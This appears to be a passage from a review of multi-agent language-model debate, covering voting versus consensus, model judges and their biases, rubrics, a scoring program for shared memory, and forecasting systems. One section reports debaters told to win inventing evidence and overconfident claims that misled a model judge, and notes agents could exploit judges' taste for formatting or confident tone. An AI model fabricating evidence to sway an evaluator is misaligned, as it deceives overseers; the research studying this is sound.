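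Agents changed 37% of their answers when working alone, so counting every change made after seeing other agents' answers as conformity would overstate their influence on each other. Of the answers they kept when working alone, agents switched 29.3% to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

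| Condition | Individual accuracy where agents disagreed | Accuracy of the vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Seeing the others' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% |

Discussion made the individual agents more accurate, but their majority vote was no more accurate than when each agent reconsidered alone. Compared with that baseline, full discussion corrected 107 wrong majority answers, made 107 correct ones wrong, and used 57% more text. An agent that switches from a wrong minority to a correct majority becomes more accurate without changing the result of the vote.

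In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the other four agents had the right answer. Accuracy was 5.6% when none did, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the count model of Choi and colleagues, each additional right neighbor raises an agent's belief by the same amount. GPT-4o instead tended to adopt the answer that most of the others gave. A single right answer did raise accuracy, as the theory of Hu and colleagues predicts, but it rarely overturned a wrong majority.

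Models differ widely in how often they change their answers without any debate. On the same exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Without a control in which models reconsider alone, an experiment can't show how much of the agreement in a debate comes from the debate.

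Hao and colleagues also tried to protect agents from bad influence by predicting which ones were likely to switch answers and encouraging the top fifth to think independently. This prevented some harmful switches but also some helpful ones, and accuracy didn't detectably improve. The researchers could identify easily swayed agents, but without a test for correctness they couldn't tell whether a switch would help or harm.

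### Stopping when the votes are stable

If later rounds change little, a program can save money by ending the debate when the votes settle. Hu and colleagues built a stopping rule to do this. After each round, their program counts how many of the seven agents are right on each question and fits a curve to the distribution of these counts. The curve models the questions as two overlapping groups because, after a few rounds, either all seven agents or none are right on most questions.

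The program then compares the new curve with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose the estimated share of agents that are right less than half the time falls from 38% to 35%. If the curves are no further apart at any other point, the statistic is 0.03. The debates stop when the statistic stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

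Under this adaptive rule, debates ended after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after the full ten. But a fixed limit of three rounds worked nearly as well. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, its accuracy was within 0.7 points of the adaptive rule's on all six datasets.

The rule is hard to apply outside a benchmark because counting how many agents are right requires an answer key. A developer could use labeled questions to find how many rounds a group typically needs, and use that number for new questions. The developer could instead track how many agents choose each answer, which requires no key. These totals can also mislead, because they stay the same when two agents swap answers, as in the number game.

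Even if measured perfectly, a plateau in the votes would show only that the agents have stopped changing their answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between responses, Gemini's debates met the rule after six rounds with only 67.7% of the answers right. Shu's judges were also almost perfectly stable after the first round, and their remaining errors were the most stable of all because every judge supported them. In a debate about blame, votes could become stable simply because some models rarely change a verdict they have given.

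### Voting or consensus

Instead of voting, a group can keep talking until enough members accept one answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared the two methods in groups of three Llama 3 8B agents, each with an expert role. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when more than half, more than two-thirds or all agreed, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds before choosing among the proposed answers.

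| Questions | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting works better than consensus on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points on average, and that consensus works better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points. They suggest that voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes them check each other's facts.

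Two-thirds of voting's advantage in reasoning comes from the murder mysteries, and that result is weak evidence about reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues report that the larger Llama 3 70B didn't show the same jump, because it had no trouble following the instructions for this task, either alone or under the consensus rules. The smaller model apparently struggled with the instructions, and voting happened to avoid that problem. On StrategyQA the two methods were practically equal. This leaves reading comprehension, where voting did much better on questions that can be answered from the text and consensus did better on those that can't.

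Consensus debates also ended sooner than voting debates, after an average of 1.4 rounds compared with 3.4, which could partly explain the small advantage of consensus on knowledge questions. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as Kaesberg and colleagues added rounds before the vote, and rose slightly as they added agents.

The design of the ballot also mattered. Under approval voting, each agent could approve any number of answers, and agents often approved all of them. The group reached no decision in 59% of cases. Kaesberg and colleagues leave this method out of their averages for voting.

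Keeping the agents apart worked better. Usually the first agent wrote an answer and the others improved on it. When every agent had to draft its own answer before reading the others', accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped exchanging messages and saw only each other's latest solutions. Asking agents to be more critical did not reliably help. These results fit Condorcet's argument, since separate drafts make errors less likely to spread from one agent to the rest.

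Majority voting assumes that a program can count matching answers, which is rarely possible with summaries. When Choi and colleagues tested debates on news summaries, they had no majority vote for comparison. They reported the score of the best agent in each round, but they could identify that agent only by using reference summaries. The scores hardly changed over three rounds.

Agents can still vote on texts if each one picks its favorite from a list, as in the debates of Becker and colleagues, but the vote then counts preferences. Condorcet's argument applies only if each agent is more likely than not to prefer the better text, and agents that mistake a more formal word for an improvement may not meet that condition. Adding more agents with the same taste will only confirm that taste.

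## A language model as the judge of a debate

A majority vote ignores the arguments. If two agents share a wrong answer and the third explains what is wrong with it, the vote is still two to one. A model that acts as judge can read the whole debate and side with the third agent. It can also choose between two summaries, which a program that counts matching answers can't do. But a judge with the power to overrule a majority can also overturn a right answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o did more harm than good when given this power.

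### A judge that can end the debate

Liang and colleagues' *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* uses a judge that ends the debate after any round in which it decides the debaters have found the correct answer. If three rounds pass without such a decision, the judge extracts a final answer from the whole transcript.

In one puzzle, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its circumference, and the solver must find how many times the rolling circle turns. Dividing the larger circumference by the smaller gives 3, and a model working alone gave that answer even after reviewing its work. In the debate, one agent pointed out that going around the larger circle adds one more turn. The judge accepted that agent's answer of 4, which is correct.

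Liang and colleagues let the judge end a debate early, and most translation debates ended after one round. When they instead fixed the number of rounds for every debate, the translations scored best with one round, but still lower than when the judge could choose when to stop.

The choice of judge mattered less than the choice of debaters. When GPT-3.5 agents debated, replacing the GPT-3.5 judge with a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, lowered the translators' grades from 3.69 to 3.47 out of 5. When Vicuna agents debated, replacing the Vicuna judge with GPT-3.5 raised the grades only from 3.20 to 3.25.

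Liang and colleagues also counted which debater the judge sided with over 200 debates. GPT-4 was the judge in all of these:

| Opening debater | Opposing debater | Opening debater won | Opposing debater won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that the judge favors debaters built on its own model. But GPT-4 was also the better translator, so a fair judge would have chosen it more often too. Having GPT-3.5 judge the same debates would have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers report the mixed debates only with GPT-4 as judge. They recommend using either one model for every role or a different model for each. Using one model for every role prevents this kind of bias, but the judge is then likely to make the same mistakes as the debaters.

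### Overruling a majority

He and colleagues had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini played a rigorous auditor, Gemini 2.0 Flash a balanced analyst and Claude Haiku 4.5 an intuitive challenger. Each answered alone and then took part in two rounds of debate. In 686 cases the final answers split two to one, and the lone agent was right in 175 of them, about one in four.

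GPT-4o then read each of these debates and ruled for one side. He and colleagues compared its rulings with those of a small classifier, a statistical program they had trained on debates with known answers.

| Arbiter | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
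| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |

An arbiter improves on the majority vote only if more than half of its reversals are right. This is hard because most majorities are already right. Suppose 1,000 debates end in a split, with the minority right in 250 and the majority right in the other 750. A judge that picks the right side 70% of the time would correct 175 wrong majorities and overturn 225 right ones, a net loss of 50 right answers. At 80%, it would correct 200 and overturn 150, a net gain of 50.

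In general, if the minority is right in a share $m$ of the splits and the judge picks the right side with probability $a$, the net gain per split is

$$am - (1-a)(1-m) = a + m - 1.$$

This is positive only if $a > 1 - m$, that is, if the judge is right more often than the majority it overrules. By the same count, GPT-4o was right in 71.0% of the splits and the majority in 74.5%.

GPT-4o did better than guessing, since it reversed 40% of the wrong majorities and 18% of the others. But the others were almost three times as common, so to break even it would have had to reverse wrong majorities at almost three times the rate at which it reversed the others. The true loss may be smaller than the table shows, because He and colleagues count every reversal toward a wrong minority as harmful. On some questions the majority may have been wrong too, and then the reversal made no difference.

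The classifier estimates the probability that the minority is right and overrules the majority only if that probability exceeds a threshold. It does not evaluate the answer itself. Its inputs are 22 measurements of each debate, such as how often each side's reasoning was endorsed, whether the minority held its position throughout, and how many agents switched without giving a substantive reason. GPT-4o supplies eight of the measurements by auditing the arguments, but the gain was still 1.43 points without those eight.

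He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the classifier was also much more cautious, making 48 reversals while GPT-4o made 164. They chose the classifier's threshold separately for each benchmark to maximize the gain on the same questions they report, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the gain. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. They don't report how GPT-4o would have done if told to overrule a majority only when nearly certain.

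The classifier did best on arithmetic, where all 11 of its reversals were right. It did poorly on common-sense questions, which can have several plausible answers. The minority was right in 47% of the splits on those questions, but the classifier reversed only five majorities, two of them wrongly. Extending the method to moral verdicts would be even harder because nobody has the labeled examples needed to train the classifier or set its threshold.

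Some measures of a debate can be calculated without labels. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) had agents discuss city planning and politics, and used measures such as how much the agents changed their positions for good reasons and whether one agent dominated. People then chose the better conducted debate in each pair they were shown. The average of the measures agreed with their choice in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 56% to 63% for a model judge's scores and 50% for chance.

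The advantage is less impressive than it looks because there were only 60 pairs for each subject, and the instructions told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which the measures also capture. The calculation also used a model's ratings of the agents' reasoning. Still, the measures had some relation to correctness. On exam questions where the opening majority was wrong, debates with high scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores.

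### Checking a claim against fixed evidence

A judge can check whether each claim in a summary follows from the article, even though nobody can prove which summary is best. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested whether debate helps with this check. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat read the same claim and the same evidence. The skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. Each judged the claim alone, read the others' arguments and judged again. If at least two then agreed, a fixed rule adopted their verdict. Otherwise, the skeptic could veto the claim.

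Across six datasets totaling 1,950 examples, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it. Three of the six differences were too small to distinguish from chance. One of the two reliable gains was from 48.5% to 50.5%, on a test where rejecting every claim would have scored 50%.

The larger gain, 8.5 points on slightly edited facts from Wikipedia, may have had nothing to do with debate, because the single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model from the panel's. When Ji compared the panel with a single reasoning model instead, the panel did slightly worse.

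The panel differed from the single judge mainly in how readily it accepted claims. On the Wikipedia facts, it accepted 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single judge, and did about as well on the unsupported ones. On scientific claims, it accepted 63% of the supported ones, compared with 70% for the single judge, and its overall accuracy was lower.

The second round added little. Ji measured how far each agent's second argument differed in meaning from everything said in the first round, and the median was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The agents' stated confidence was not much help in telling whether they were right. When they stated a confidence of 90% or more, they were right about 58% of the time, less often than when they stated between 60% and 70%.

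Ji also had a program rewrite the agents' instructions based on their mistakes. The best version raised accuracy by about five points, but every version got the same 49 of the 120 test claims wrong. Copies of one model with the same evidence can point out details the others overlooked, but none has a source the others lack.

### What sways a judge

Besides swapping the order of two answers, researchers test judges for bias by changing other things that shouldn't matter, such as length or tone. Some verdicts change by chance even when a model sees exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract one rate from the other:

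$$\text{bias} = \text{share changed by the alteration} - \text{share changed by repetition}.$$

If 12% of verdicts change when the answers swap places and 4% change when the judge repeats the comparison in the same order, the bias is the difference, 8 percentage points. By this measure, a judge counts as biased only if the difference is above 5 points even after allowing for the statistical margin of error.

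Position bias has become much weaker in language models. The five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) also found almost no position bias in five slightly older models, but the test was easier because the two answers were identical and a judge only had to notice this and call a tie. But Soumik also cites a benchmark by Bellibatlu in which eight of nine judges tended to choose option A whatever it contained.

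Length and formatting had much larger effects. Soumik compared short answers with padded versions almost three times as long, and plain prose with the same content with formatting marks added. The scores show how much more often a judge chose the longer or formatted answer than the other one. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, 0 means it had no preference, and a negative score means it preferred the other answer.

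| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of them. Some preference for formatting might be reasonable, since it can make a text easier to read, but in a debate an agent could gain an advantage just by presenting its case as a bulleted list.

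Confident wording can also sway a model judge, so an agent that honestly expresses uncertainty may lose to one that doesn't. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists an authoritative tone among the features that model judges are known to favor. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which model judges, unlike people, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty.

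Debaters who are told to win can exploit this. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents argue over whether a piece of AI-written work contained a mistake. Competing agents invented evidence and made overconfident claims. When GPT-4o-mini debated DeepSeek-R1, with another copy of GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge scored 24.9 out of 100 at detecting mistakes. GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 82.2.

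The same team then told the debaters to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, and had a program check that every quotation matched its source word for word. The score rose to 82.1, about the same as GPT-4o-mini scored alone. In one comparison, swapping the judge changed the score by 22.9 points in competitive debates but by only 0.03 in these collaborative debates. The quotation check would also work for questions that no test can settle, because it only requires comparing each quotation with its source.

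In game-theoretic terms, competition doesn't guarantee that a debate informs the judge, because a debater that gains only from winning has no reason to let its statements depend on the truth. In the worst case, the statements carry no information, and the judge can do no better than decide as if there had been no debate. A judge that is swayed by them can do worse. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and other researchers have found settings where competitive debate does inform the judge.

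Cheaper judges may bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. These cost 37 times less than the language models from 2026 and give more consistent verdicts. But all eight typed decision models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and several favored an answer if the prompt claimed that most people preferred it, which is a reason not to tell such a judge how the agents voted. Tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

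### Priorities in a prompt and scores on a rubric

A designer can try to limit a judge's discretion by writing down what it should consider. In their prompt, Lukassen and colleagues listed six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. The typed decision models received this instruction, but the order still influenced them, so forbidding a bias does not reliably remove it.

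A list of criteria specifies what the judge should consider but not which criteria take priority. A designer could rank them, for example by having the judge compare helpfulness only when two answers are equally accurate. But then a trivial difference in accuracy would outweigh a large difference in helpfulness, and the judge would still have to decide when two answers are equally accurate.

A *rubric* asks for a score on each criterion. Soumik's has five, each scored from 1 to 5. Suppose a judge scores two summaries like this:

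| | Accuracy | Relevance | Completeness | Clarity | Depth of reasoning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Summary B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |

B wins if the designer adds the scores without weighting them. If accuracy counts double, the summaries tie at 25, and if it counts triple, A wins by 30 to 29. The rubric makes the disagreement visible, but the result depends on weights that someone has to choose.

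Soumik left this choice to the judge, which filled in the rubric and then gave its verdict separately, so it could score B higher and still choose A. The rubric alone produced no statistically significant improvement. It was most useful when the judge also had to reason step by step and saw each pair in both orders, with a tie declared if its verdicts differed. This combination raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0%.

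Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, give the rubric a smaller role. Advocates argue for each of two answers, and a judge scores their arguments on criteria such as relevance and accuracy. A jury of models then reads the debate and decides by majority, using the judge's scores only to break ties. The jurors play characters such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker. On tasks such as writing and ethics, the characters raised agreement with people by 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 points on coding, math and factual questions. The jurors were all copies of one model, so they had the same knowledge, though their characters changed what they paid attention to.

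### A program that can leave a conflict open

A fixed formula removes the judge's discretion at the moment of decision. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, wrote such a program for agents that store facts in a shared memory. When a new claim contradicts a stored one, the program gives each a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{3}(\text{recency} + \text{evidence} + \text{trust}).$$

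Recency starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours. Evidence depends on the type of source and ranges from 1.00 for verified user input to 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim, with 0.90 for a database record and 0.75 for a document. Trust is the agent's past accuracy on the subject and starts at 0.5. The program ignores the agent's stated confidence. If the two claims' scores differ by less than 0.05, the program keeps the old claim in use and stores the new one as an unresolved alternative.

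Suppose the memory of a customer-service system holds a refund period of 30 days, and an agent now reports 14 days:

| Claim | Recency | Evidence | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, from a day-old database record | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.633 |
| 14 days, new, with no source | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.600 |
| 14 days, new, from a document | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.750 |

Without a source, the new claim scores only 0.033 less than the old one, so the program keeps both. The new claim wins by 0.117 if a document supports it, even though the program rates databases as more reliable than documents. A designer who thinks that a day makes no difference to a refund policy would need a different formula. The person who sets the weights, the values for each source and the threshold now has the discretion that the judge had.

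Jlassi and colleagues compared the program with the common practice of keeping the newest claim. These are the results on an artificial benchmark:

| | Keep the newest claim | Scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 96.6% | 57.7% |
| Right, as a share of decided cases | 58.8% | 69.2% |
| Right, as a share of all cases | 56.8% | 39.9% |
| Wrong claim beat an available right one, as a share of decided cases | 23.3% | 12.7% |

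Per 1,000 cases, the program avoided about 151 wrong choices of the kind in the last row but left about 388 more cases undecided. It is therefore better if one such error does more harm than about 2.6 undecided cases. This might be true for a patient's medical record, but not for a system that has to answer every query immediately.

The program always gives the same result when claims arrive in the same order, so anyone can replay a decision and see which part of the score settled it. But when several agents wrote to the memory at the same time, which claim stayed in use often varied between runs. Jlassi and colleagues argue that model judges are less predictable, but they didn't include one in the comparison.

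A formula like this could settle which date or price a summary should give, but not which summary is better, because the age and source of a sentence are weak evidence of how well it is written. With a rubric, the system could still keep both answers when their scores are close, but the designer would have to decide how small a difference is too small to trust.

### Scoring a judge when several verdicts are defensible

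Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from people who each had to choose one option. This works badly when a person thinks more than one option is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition *rating indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement because it can arise within one person. For example, someone may consider a comment toxic if it is sincere and harmless if it is a joke, but be unable to tell which it is.

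Suppose 100 people read such a comment. Thirty consider it toxic, 40 consider it harmless, and 30 think either label is reasonable. If everyone must pick one label and the undecided split evenly, "harmless" wins by 55 to 45. If the undecided all choose "toxic" out of caution, "toxic" wins by 60 to 40. The official right answer changes even though nobody's opinion of the comment does. A judge that assesses the comment as these people do, but resolves its doubts differently, would be marked wrong.

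Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and judges to mark *every* option they consider reasonable. In the example, 60% of people would mark "toxic" and 70% would mark "harmless", which gives the pair (0.6, 0.7). Researchers can collect a judge's answers in the same way and compute the average squared difference. A judge that also produces (0.6, 0.7) has an error of 0. One that always marks both options produces (1, 1) and has an error of

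$$\frac{(1-0.6)^2 + (1-0.7)^2}{2} = 0.125,$$

so a judge can't get a perfect score simply by approving everything.

Guerdan and colleagues also prove that researchers can't reconstruct these sets from single choices unless the instructions specify what to do in cases of doubt. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option for comments that could reasonably receive either label would be enough.

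The method used to validate judges can change which one looks best. When eight models rated the toxicity of online comments, the usual method, in which people mark only one option, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. A new method, which lets people mark several options, ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude was 30% less consistent with human decisions. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models and 11 rating tasks, reports that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one the new method selects.

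The same approach would suit the blame debates. A judge of the Disneyland dispute could mark both "neither is at fault" and "the girlfriend is at fault" as reasonable, and researchers could compare its choices with the verdicts people consider reasonable. The approach requires a fixed list of options, so researchers could use it for summaries only by asking questions such as which of two summaries is better or whether they tie.

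When more than one verdict is reasonable, Guerdan and colleagues let whoever uses the judge decide what to do. The moderator of a children's forum might remove any comment that many people could reasonably call toxic, while the editor of a political forum might keep the same comment because many could also reasonably call it harmless.

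## A supervisor that looks for evidence between conflicting forecasts

A judge that only reads a debate can weigh only what the agents have written. If one agent gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 70%, they may have read different news, and looking up a missing fact may help more than comparing their arguments. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which a supervisor looks up such facts. Researchers can score the supervisor once the outcomes are known.

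### Scoring and averaging forecasts

The *Brier score* of a forecast is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't pay. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$. The second part comes from the event's own unpredictability, so scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable.

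A plain average of the forecasts is already a good arbiter. The average of 30% and 70% is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Picking one of the two agents at random would score 0.29 on average. For $M$ forecasts with average $\bar p$,

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the agents do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. A supervisor is worth using only if it beats the averaged forecast.

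### From ten forecasts to one

The AIA Forecaster works in five steps:

1. Ten copies of a model, by default OpenAI's o3, research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and writes down a probability and its reasoning.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, reads all the reasoning and lists the points of disagreement.
3. It runs searches on those points, often to check a claim or find out how frequently similar events happen.
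4. It writes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. If the rating is "high", the program uses the new forecast. Otherwise it uses the plain average.
5. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The ten agents never read each other's work, so they can't conform. Suppose they are forecasting whether a parliament will pass a bill by June. Some forecast 70% because they believe a committee has approved it, and others forecast 30% because they believe it hasn't. The supervisor can look up the committee's record. If the committee has approved the bill, the supervisor may give a probability above 70%, which no average of these forecasts could do.

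The last step corrects for hedging. In one example, o3 estimated that a swimming record had a chance of more than 99% of surviving any given week, but answered 97% to allow for unknowns. The correction, called *Platt scaling*, replaces $p$ with

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}, \qquad a = \sqrt{3}.$$

This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Moving from 60% to 67% improves the expected score only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time.

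Other models may need the opposite correction. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini was too confident that events would happen. They improved its scores by pulling its forecasts toward 30%, more strongly when the forecasts were above 30%. A developer needs questions with known outcomes to find out which correction a system needs.

### Weighing the forecasts or searching for evidence

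Alur and colleagues compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting benchmark. These are the scores before the correction for hedging:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| One forecast picked at random | 0.1182 |
| A model weighs the forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
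| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that searches for evidence | 0.1125 |

The model that weighed the forecasts did worse than their plain average. Alur and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. Suppose nine agents forecast 20% and one forecasts 80%. The average is 26%, which gets a Brier score of 0.07 (lower is better) if the event doesn't happen. If the lone agent's argument moves the model to 50%, the score is 0.25.

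The supervisor that searched did better than the average of the agents' forecasts, and it beat all ten agents on 3.8% of questions. The model without searches did so on 0.6%. An average can never beat every agent, because it lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

But the supervisor's lead over the average is only 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues don't report whether it could be due to chance. Their two scores for using a single forecast, 0.1182 and 0.1199, differ by more than this lead. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of searching. The supervisor fell back on the average unless it was highly confident, while the model without searches always had to use its own number. Giving that model the same fallback would show how much of the gain came from the fallback itself.

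### Results against people and markets

The final scores include the correction for hedging. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The market's forecast is the price at which traders bet on the event.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Heavily traded markets |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | not tested |
| Market price | not available for all questions | 0.1106 |
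| o3 alone | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |

The difference from the superforecasters could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The second, harder set had 322 markets, each with forecasts for five different dates. The market did better than AIA Forecaster there, but a mix of about one-third AIA Forecaster and two-thirds market price scored 0.106, slightly better than the market alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained some information that the price didn't reflect.

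It is unclear how much the supervisor contributed to the score of 0.1076. Alur and colleagues credit it with making the final forecasts more accurate, but they also report 0.1076 for the plain average after the same correction.

The evidence that the agents' own searches help is much stronger. On 64 markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, it scored 0.1002 with searches and 0.3609 without them. The score without searches is worse than always saying 50% would get. The searches couldn't reveal the outcomes because the events hadn't happened yet. In tests on past events they can, and about 1.65% of search results there contained information from after the forecast date, although removing the suspicious cases hardly changed the scores.

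### When the agents share their evidence

Li and colleagues tested a version of the AIA Forecaster in which every method had to use the same fixed documents. On 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, it had a Brier score of 0.1897, where lower is better. Forecasting 23.2% for every question, the share of these events that happened, would have scored 0.1782. With fixed documents, the supervisor couldn't search for outside evidence, which is its main advantage. The test also used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the result is weak evidence about the original system's performance.

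Shared evidence limits averaging too. If the agents' errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $c$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right).$$

Averaging ten agents' forecasts reduces the error variance to a tenth of a single agent's if their errors are independent, but only to 82% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. When Li and colleagues had three agents debate after reading the same documents, one round removed about three-quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

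Li and colleagues then gave half the documents to all three agents and divided the rest among them. The agents exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities. Before any correction, this setup scored 0.1647, which improved on the 0.1815 for ordinary debate. Nearly all of the gain came from hiding the probabilities, since agents that read the same documents but exchanged only arguments scored 0.1649. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents also helped, with a score of 0.2212 compared with 0.2426.

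Using different models may also help. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three AI forecasters read each other's forecasts and reasoning and then revise their own, without new searches. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same background information, revision improved their median forecast by about 4% on log loss, a score that heavily penalizes confident errors. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve. The 4% gain was the only statistically significant result among four comparisons, and Schneider and Schramm didn't adjust for multiple comparisons.

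### Agreement and forecast errors

*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested whether forecasts are more reliable when the agents agree, using price forecasts for 232 assets, mostly shares, over four overlapping three-month periods. Gemini models made the forecasts from seven investment perspectives, including ones labeled "Sherlock Holmes" and "Niccolo Machiavelli". Ramdowar sorted the 928 results by how far the seven forecasts differed and compared the error of their average with the error of predicting no price change.

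| Disagreement | Error of the seven agents' average | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 points | 9.89 points |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

Wider disagreement predicted larger errors, but the errors of the no-change forecast grew just as much. The agents disagreed more about volatile assets, whose prices are harder to predict. Their agreement therefore identified easy cases but was not evidence of skill in forecasting them. Choosing the quarter of assets with the steadiest past prices gave an even lower error (7.97 points) than choosing by agreement, but the difference almost vanished when Ramdowar left out one of the four periods.

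The agents also predicted small changes, with a median of about 3%. If they predict a 3% rise and the price falls 20%, their error is 23 points, compared with 20 for a forecast of no change. Such forecasts can't be much more or less accurate than predicting no change, so agreement among forecasters who predict larger changes might be more informative. Ramdowar founded the company behind the platform, though the results are not favorable to it.

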